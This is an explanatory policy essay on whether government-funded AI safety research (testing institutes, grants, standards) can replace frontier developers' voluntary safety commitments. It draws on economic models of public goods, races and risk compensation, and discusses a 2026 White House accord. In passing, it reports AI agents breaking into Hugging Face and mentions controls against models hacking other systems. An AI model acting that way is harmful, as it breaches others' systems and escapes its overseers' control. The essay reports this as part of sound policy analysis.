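# Can government-funded AI safety research replace companies' voluntary commitments?

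## What companies promise and what governments fund

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised governments that they will test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and report what they find. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law requires the companies to make or keep them. Over the same period, several governments have built up their own safety research, which taxpayers fund and officials direct. Some people argue that this research should take over the protective work that the commitments were supposed to do. Others would leave that work to the companies, and still others want legal requirements.

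### The promises

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July those four companies, with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, agreed to eight promises, and the text appeared as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In brief, the companies undertook to:

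1. test new models, using both staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks ("red-teaming", in which testers attack a system as an adversary would);
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from thieves and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
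5. give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and what it is fit for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, but whether it has "prioritized" a line of research is largely a matter of opinion. The eighth promise is about AI's benefits and does little to protect people from its harms.

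The promises were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Read literally, they also excluded any later model that only matched the leading one.

The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The broadcaster Michigan Public (2023) reported at the time that there was no exact outline of how officials could make a company keep its promises. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said the government would use every lever it had but added that "we do need legislation." Eight more firms made the same promises in September 2023. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from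 Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies agreed in 2023 to test their models but did not say how the results would affect their decisions to release them. A company could find something alarming, publish the finding, release the model anyway and still keep its promise.

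On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all 16, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025).

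In the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces unofficially, each company promises to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced, and to explain which safeguards will keep the risk below them. If no safeguard can do so, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also reaffirmed the eight promises of 2023 and widened the scope to include models that match the most advanced ones, so companies that are catching up are now covered too.

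Each company still sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's release but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

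The version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted, for example, ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known agent than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards for a model at that level must be in place during development.

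Other frameworks are looser. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine and for halting development in eight. Companies also revise the documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from February 2026 onward.

Companies continue to make such promises. In September 2026, six company leaders signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

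### The research

Governments fund safety research to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI. This research takes roughly four forms.

The most visible form of government-funded safety research is the testing institute inside government. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). One aim, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to ensure that developers "are not marking their own homework". AISI's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Ministers also argued in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) for testing inside government because some tests bear on national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only a state has.

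In a recent example of government-funded research, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, but AISI could test its model without any promise from the company because the weights are public.

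The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its current name and describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Safety is only part of its job, because it must also guard American technology against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

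Governments also use grants to pay outside researchers. AISI runs a grants programme alongside its own laboratory work, and *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists research grants among the main results of the 2024 meeting. A grant can support an academic with an idea that no company is pursuing, but it does not by itself give that academic access to an unreleased model.

Governments can support research with computing time as well as money. Experiments on large models need more processing power than most universities own, so the UK provides Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that ministers announced in 2023 as the country's AI Research Resource. It serves AI research in general, so it counts as safety funding only to the extent that safety researchers get to use it.

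Measurement and standards work is the least visible of the four. Two laboratories can test the same model and get different answers because they phrased the questions differently or gave the model a different number of attempts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to running such tests so that others can reproduce and trust them. A later draft, open for comment until February 2027, concerns "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. NIST offers its benchmark guide for "voluntary adoption", so developers don't have to follow it.

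### Four jobs

Suppose a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Protecting the public takes four steps. Somebody has to discover this ability, and somebody has to devise a remedy, such as a filter that blocks the relevant answers. The developer then has to put the filter into the product, a step called adoption. Finally, somebody has to check that the filter is there and working.

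| Job | What companies have promised | What public research supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hazard | Testing by staff and outside experts | Independent evaluations; better test methods |
| Devising a remedy | Investment in safeguards and safety research | In-house and grant-funded work on safeguards |
| Getting it used | Safeguards before release; no release above a threshold | Findings, advice and guidance, with no power over release |
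| Checking that it was used | Public reports; some disclosure to governments | Tests of safeguards, mostly where the company allows them |

Promises and research overlap most on the first two jobs, since both companies and institutes look for hazards and work on remedies. They have had limited success so far on the hardest problems. In November 2026, AISI told the British prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Some dangers may therefore not yet have a remedy for anyone to adopt, whoever funds the research.

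The two differ most in adoption. Only the developer can change its model or hold it back, and companies promised to do so in the Seoul commitments. A public institute can show a company what is wrong and propose a repair. When ministers founded AISI, they wrote that it would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents this appeal alongside plans to consider stronger legal protections.

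Checking a company's commitments means asking whether it did what it promised (compliance) and whether doing so gives enough protection (adequacy). A company can comply fully with a weak framework. The companies have agreed to report on themselves, and under the Seoul text they are expected to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their adherence. Institutes have the skills to look into both questions, but for a closed model they need pre-release access, meaning permission to test it before the public can use it.

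Companies have mostly given that permission voluntarily. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, some firms agreed to open their models to AISI before release (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*). CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the US government's newest arrangement for reviewing frontier models as a voluntary framework. Much public testing therefore depends on company promises, which complicates any plan to replace those promises with testing.

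### What "replace" can mean

People who ask whether public research can replace voluntary commitments may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean *doing the same job*. The question is then whether, for each of the four jobs, a public body can do what the company promised. The answer could easily be yes for finding hazards and no for adoption.

Replacing a promise may mean making it unnecessary. Public work could protect people so well that it would hardly matter what a developer had promised. For instance, British officials have used AI in two pilots to help find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. Fixing such weaknesses makes a dangerous model less useful to an attacker, whether or not AI companies keep their promises. It is unclear how many dangers allow this kind of defence.

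Or they may mean *taking the promise's place as a government's main policy*. Ministers have limited time and money, and could spend them on laboratories instead of negotiating pledges. This is a political choice, and a government could make it even if the research left some of the four jobs undone, though it would then need to say who would do them.

### Binding rules

A third option, besides promises and research, is a binding rule, which is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce. Such a rule can repeat a promise almost word for word. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The company still drafts the framework and defines its own thresholds, but it is legally required to follow what it wrote.

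The European Union combines legal obligations with voluntary commitments. Its AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models, and a separate code of practice shows them a way to comply. *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), explains that a company may decline to sign the code. It must still comply with the Act. Parts of the code are fairly specific. For example, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

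Rules may also influence companies' promises before taking effect. As American and European deadlines approached in 2026, five developers published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still found that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. The timing suggests that the rules had some effect, though companies also had other reasons to revise their frameworks.

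A rule that requires testing works only if the test is useful and officials can tell a good result from a bad one. Public research can supply both the test and the expertise. In its founding paper for AISI, the UK government listed methods of verifying compliance with regulation among the tools the institute might build, but stated that AISI is not a regulator and will not determine regulations.

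## The case for public research in place of company promises

The argument for relying on public research instead of company promises comes largely from economics. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Safety knowledge is a public good. One developer's use of it leaves no less for the others, and nobody can easily shut the others out. A company that pays for such knowledge collects only part of its value, so companies pay for too little of it.
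2. Companies have a stake in the results of their own tests, since a bad result can delay or sink a product.
3. A government has no product to protect. It can publish what it learns and serve every developer, and the public, at once.
4. The state should therefore pay for safety research, and the public should rely on that research instead of on what companies promise.

Many people accept that the state should pay for safety research, which is half of the argument's last step. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on requiring AI developers to carry insurance, calls public grants "essential" because the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), by researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, treats the public-good view as an argument for more public investment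 but does not recommend any policy.

Others have suggested how much to spend on safety research or how to fund it. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also reports that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, should pay for safety research.

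No one seems to have defended in print the other half of the view, that public research can replace companies' promises. This strong form is still worth testing, because a government could adopt it in practice without ever arguing for it, simply by funding an institute and letting the pledges lapse.

### A worked example

Suppose a study of some safeguard costs $10 million, and the finding is worth $4 million to each of five developers, before counting the cost of using it. No developer will fund the study alone, even though the finding is worth $20 million to the five together, twice what the study costs. They could split the bill at $2 million each, but each would do better by letting the other four pay, since the finding will spread anyway. Economists call this free-riding. The state can fix it by paying for the study, and this part of the argument holds even if the companies are careful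 and honest.

Developers then have to use the finding. Building the safeguard into a model delays its release, which costs each developer 6. The private gain is still 4, so each would lose 2 by adopting the safeguard, and none does. If all five adopted it, the public would gain 50, and the total benefit would be 70 against a total cost of 30. Without adoption, the finding goes unused and the state gets nothing for the 10 it spent.

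A second study might help by finding a quicker way to install the safeguard. If this cuts the cost from 6 to 3, each developer gains 1 by using the safeguard and will do so without any promise or law. Adoption then costs 15 in total and still brings 70, for a net gain of 55, compared with 40 if the companies were forced to adopt the slow version. The second study is therefore the better choice if it works and costs less than 15. If it fails, something else has to cover the missing 2: a legal duty, a subsidy, or a promise that a company would lose more than 2 in reputation by breaking.

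Research alone is enough when a remedy exists and every developer whose model poses the danger expects to gain at least as much as it loses by using the remedy. This is a demanding condition because it must hold for every such developer. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish "single best-shot" goods, where one success serves everybody, from "weakest link" goods, where the least careful participant sets the level of protection. Discovering a remedy is a best-shot problem, which one public laboratory can solve for the whole world, but adoption is often a weakest-link problem. If four of five developers install a filter against requests for help with a pathogen, anyone who wants that help can still go to the fifth.

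Public research can show developers that a safeguard is worth more to them, as well as reduce what they must give up for it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety. A better technique provides more safety for the same sacrifice, while good evidence of a danger can persuade a developer to sacrifice more. In the example, a government evaluation that convinced a developer it would gain 7 from the safeguard rather than 4 would work as well as reducing the sacrifice the safeguard requires.

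That reasoning assumes developers choose the measures that give the most safety for the cost. In a post, Redwood Research warns that they often won't. A company under pressure from staff, outside assessors or regulators will choose whatever satisfies those people, and may pass over a cheap, effective technique for a more visible one. The post's author still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside companies will remove an important part of the risk by installing cheap techniques, but has become less keen on that approach and keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

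How much a developer loses by delaying also depends on its position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced each other, choosing between safe and unsafe development, while the experimenters varied how much each participant stood to lose by taking risks. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. People playing a game may behave very differently from a company's board, but if the result carries over, a safeguard that is worthwhile while a developer is comfortably ahead may stop being worthwhile once a rival overtakes it.

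### How far the premises hold

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives two reasons to expect companies to underfund research. Intangible assets such as algorithms benefit rivals more often than other assets do, and basic research has large upfront costs. Both reasons apply more strongly to exploratory work whose uses nobody can yet foresee than to a company tuning a filter for its own chatbot, because that company keeps most of the benefit.

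*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety spending by one supplier of a language model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The agencies suffer when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, while the supplier earns only the access fees it can bargain for. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because the fees do not fully repay it for the benefit its safety work brings the agencies. Frontier developers are mostly in the supplier's position, which supports the first premise, although Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic or unqualified answers, not catastrophes.

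Companies also have reason to spend too little because many of the harms from AI fall on outsiders, and public funding for research does not change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent, which causes the victims psychological and social harm. The state can solve the problem of rivals copying a finding by buying the finding, but a developer that gets it free still has little reason to act on it if strangers bear the harm. This is the gap in the worked example between the developer's gain of 4 and the public's gain of 50.

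The second premise, that companies have a stake in the results of their own tests, is hard to dispute, but it supports the case for public research less than it seems to. The stake is a reason to check companies' results, but it does not make them wrong, and a developer's own staff usually know the model best. Governments have stakes too. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, for example, also has to defend American technology against foreign regulation.

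A government also cannot always publish what it learns. Blomquist and colleagues point out that countries may keep safety tools to themselves to stay ahead of other nations. They also describe a "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can make a model easier to oversee but can also help people build riskier applications. They consider test protocols, tools that detect harmful content, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms fairly easy to separate from capabilities, unlike reliability improvements and alignment research, which aims to make models pursue what people intend.

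The government can therefore serve everyone with the first kind of work but will hesitate over the second. Research that a government shares only with its own country's companies is what economists call a club good, like a satellite network. It may still be worth paying for, but it does not protect anyone from a foreign developer who never sees it.

### Who stays responsible

Blomquist and colleagues take the public-good view seriously but warn that calling safety a *global* public good could dilute accountability. People now tend to hold the leading developers and their host states responsible for AI safety, which gives clear moral grounds for demanding that they act. Few organisations can build a frontier model, and even fewer can decide to withhold one. If responsibility is spread across everyone, it easily becomes unclear who in particular must act. The paper compares this to climate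 policy, where critics object to treaties that impose uniform duties for a problem that countries caused unequally.

The warning applies more strongly to replacing companies' commitments than to funding research. A government can pay for a study without excusing anyone from responsibility. But if it also tells the public that its institute is handling safety, a developer can blame the institute when something goes wrong.

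Some ways of raising the money would make the companies pay for the research. Jones's GPU tax would charge the most to the companies that buy the most chips. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests legally requiring developers to insure themselves through a single joint body. Because that body would bear the losses from accidents anywhere in the industry, it would get the full benefit of research that prevents them and would have good reason to fund it. Under the tax, a developer could pay its share and ignore the findings, but the joint insurer could at least charge more to developers that ignored them.

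### Does public money displace private spending?

If the state pays for safety research, companies may do less of their own. Blomquist and colleagues raise a version of this worry, arguing that a company has less reason to invest in advances if it must share them while bearing the cost of developing them. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that works through a simple model of an AI lab, uses the standard term "crowding out" to describe a lab cutting back its own safety work because outsiders have done some.

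Tsoy's model shows how complete the displacement can be. Each firm has a target level of safety effort, *k*ₘ, at which a further unit would cost as much as it saves. If the supplier's safety work is worth *s* units to the firm, the firm adds only what is missing:

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *s*)

If the target is 100, the firm adds 70 when the supplier contributes 30, and 40 when the supplier contributes 60. The total stays at 100 until the supplier alone provides more than that, and by then the firm has stopped contributing. Tsoy emphasises that the total never falls, which is somewhat reassuring, but the supplier has to contribute more than 100 to raise it. The same would be true of a government that took the supplier's place. If it contributed 60 units, it would save the companies a good deal of money without making anyone safer.

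A subsidy works differently because the target in Tsoy's formula rises as the price of a unit of safety work falls. Under one plausible assumption, that accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety training, halving the price raises the target from 100 to about 141. Public research should have the same effect if it makes a company's own safety work cheaper, but research that supplies finished protection is more likely to replace what the company would have done.

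Some public research displaces no company research, because no company would have done it. Exploratory work is the obvious example, and the public-good argument is also strongest there. Tsoy's result comes from a theoretical model with identical firms and no catastrophes, so it is weak evidence about how much displacement is happening among frontier developers. It does give grant committees a reason to ask whether a company would have paid for the work anyway.

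### When safer technology means more speed

Public research could produce a safety breakthrough and still fail to reduce risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align. Researchers tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems on the market are just as risky as before.

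One explanation is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. This can happen even when a lab has no rival. *Notes on risk compensation* models a lab that wants its AI to be capable and also wants to survive. Outside safety work lets the lab build a more capable AI at the same level of risk, so it will probably choose more capability, and its chance of survival may or may not improve.

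In the simplest version of that model, safety work can even make a catastrophe more likely. A lab won't deploy a system it considers too dangerous, so that system causes no accidents. If safety work makes the system somewhat safer, deploying it becomes worthwhile, and the risk rises from zero. The extreme results depend on the assumption that more capability is always worth having, without limit. Commercial aviation has a limit, since an airline gains almost nothing by flying recklessly. The first safety improvements led to more crashes because people began to fly, but later ones made each flight less dangerous. In stock-car racing, going slightly faster often wins, and drivers seem to offset much of any safety gain by taking more risks. Frontier AI looks more like stock-car racing for as long as a small lead brings in customers.

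Competition enters the picture with what AI researchers call the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an aligned AI system compared with an equivalent unaligned one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race. Safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. The two are linked, because a more powerful system can be harder to make safe:

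*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ), with *p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

Here *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, *p* is performance, and *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the amounts of computing power it uses for safety and performance. *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly adding more improves results. The parameter θ represents the safety tax by measuring how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

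Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes everyone less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if it is smaller. If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer uses four times as much computing power for both purposes, the odds of avoiding a disaster halve when θ is 2 and rise by about 41% when θ is 0.5. Whether a general subsidy improves safety therefore depends on a number nobody has measured well.

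Subsidising only one developer also gives odd results. A large enough subsidy makes the race very safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take more care, but a modest one can make the race less safe. Backing a developer who takes safety *much* more seriously than its rivals usually helps, at least if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, but backing one who is only somewhat more careful often increases the danger. The researchers found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many settings and did not prove them. They also modelled cheap computing power, which a developer can use for anything, rather than free safety knowledge. The lesson for governments is mainly about the form of support, because a developer may use money or chips to improve performance rather than safety.

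*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) deals with safety knowledge more directly. In its model, two states race to be first with a technology such as an AI weapon. At each stage, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. Losing the race gives a higher payoff than that, by an amount that depends on the enmity between the states, so each would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

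In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and the weaker version of the weapon carries a 5% chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. As long as the powerful version carries a chance above about 20%, both states can settle on holding it back until they have mastered it. If the chance falls below about 17%, the only stable outcome is that both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. So if researchers reduce it to 16%, the weapon is safer than before, but each deployment carries a 16% chance of disaster instead of 5% or none.

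The trap ends once both states are deploying at full power, because every further improvement in safety then lowers the overall risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they were already taking the risk, so safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. The same pattern holds with more than two competitors, and when a disaster harms only the side that caused it, which makes it easier to imagine among companies.

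Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making the less powerful versions safe so that states will choose those. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful, but either course is hard to reconcile with the third premise, that the great advantage of a public laboratory is that it can publish what it finds.

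In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the benefit of more productive safety research would be lost to a race among AI companies. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. A catastrophe would ruin them all, but arriving first brings a commercial prize. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a published scenario and the highest the paper considers.

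| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old pace | Risk after they speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 75% | 75% | none |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Companies do race faster as safety improves, and this cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement. On these numbers, risk compensation should lower expectations of public research, but it isn't a reason to stop funding it.

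Even so, doubling the productivity of safety research leaves the risk at 44%. In the same model, a common limit on the computing power that companies use to develop stronger models lowers the risk to about 6%, even if safety research doesn't improve. Under this drastic rule, companies would have to use less than a thousandth of their computing power for stronger models, and going from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts would take 69 months instead of 18.

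## The case for leaving safety to company commitments

The case for company commitments starts from the fact that a safeguard works only once a developer builds it into a model. In this view, developers are the right people to keep their models safe because they have the models, the staff and the computing power. They can write a commitment in weeks and revise it as they learn, and they will hesitate to break it because customers, investors and courts could hold them to it. A law passed too early, however, could require everyone to follow a practice that turns out to be wrong.

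Some supporters see commitments as a first stage. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said "this is a start" after signing the newest American commitments in September 2026, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Others would be content with commitments alone. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October as very enthusiastic about a White House policy of not regulating AI.

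### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and it fills one page. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

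1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team with the power to make sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
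4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Both were among the first seven companies to make the 2023 commitments. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

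The September text contained no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. The list below combines the commitments in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) with the roadmaps added in The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

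| What each company is to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Draw up roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
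| Try to convene the independent board committee, which will review whether the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but have no deadline for finishing an audit or putting the safeguards fully into practice. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor. The White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, and a company that misses a date faces no clear penalty.

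It is also unclear who outside the companies will check. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the audit or give it to the government.

The task force does intend to follow up. Its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, will run a working group on the accord with the national cyber director (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. However, the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence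 Force*), and its first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

The task force adopted its charter at that meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027, after both of the companies' deadlines.

Clayton may also let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. A body for AI companies with similar powers could enforce the accord, although the companies would have a large say in what it enforced.

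The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank, so one would expect it to favour self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, its analyst Juan Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

### Who knows the models best

Trump made the argument from expertise to reporters after the September meeting. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

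A stronger version of this argument is that developers have better access to their models than outsiders do. A developer can examine a model every day during training, look at its internal workings and rerun a failed test as often as its computing budget allows. Outsiders usually see a model late and briefly. If a model becomes dangerous during training, only the developer's staff can notice in time, and they are asked to watch for this under the accord's first layer.

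Trump's version of this case is hard to reconcile with the accord he had just signed, because the accord's third layer depends on outsiders being able to assess the companies' controls. Government testers at AISI already evaluate advanced models.

A company can also know about a problem and fail to act. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accord's internal team and board committee are meant to make managers listen to such concerns, but their success will depend on how much power each company gives them.

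### Speed, and the danger of early rules

The accord is the best evidence that companies can make commitments quickly. Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted it, began thinking about it at a state dinner only the week before the signing, according to a source in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). Congress has moved much more slowly. Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI.

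Some of this speed came from leaving out dates and the standards for the companies' controls. The companies and the task force took another nine weeks to add dates to a single page, and the companies have yet to write the standards.

Supporters also argue that waiting to legislate leads to better laws. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford explains that early rules are hard to get right because lawmakers have to anticipate harms that researchers have barely studied, and the safeguards they might require are also new. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a cautionary example. Lawmakers meant it to protect the environment, but its reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects.

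Under Wildeford's alternative, companies first set their own policies, then agree on broader goals with governments, and gradually learn which practices work. Governments can then turn the good practices into law. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators required them.

There is no settled way to audit a frontier model, so a law that prescribed a method now would be partly guesswork. If the six companies' auditors try different methods under the accord, legislators could later require whichever finds the most problems. But legislators would need to see the results, and the accord doesn't promise them access.

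Companies that are free to revise a promise can also weaken it. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google said it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It officially dropped that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford acknowledges that the change may have been justified. If so, flexibility worked as its supporters say it should, but people who had relied on the original promise still lost its protection.

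### What makes a promise costly to break

In the example of the five developers, a promise works only if a company would lose more by breaking it than the 2 it would lose by adopting the safeguard. Supporters expect the public, customers and the courts to impose that loss.

The leaders signed the accord personally, beside a president who called it "morally binding". If one of their companies backs out, it risks public anger and a push for the regulation it hoped to avoid. Wildeford thinks companies take such risks to their reputation seriously, but stresses that the threat works only while governments and the public are paying attention.

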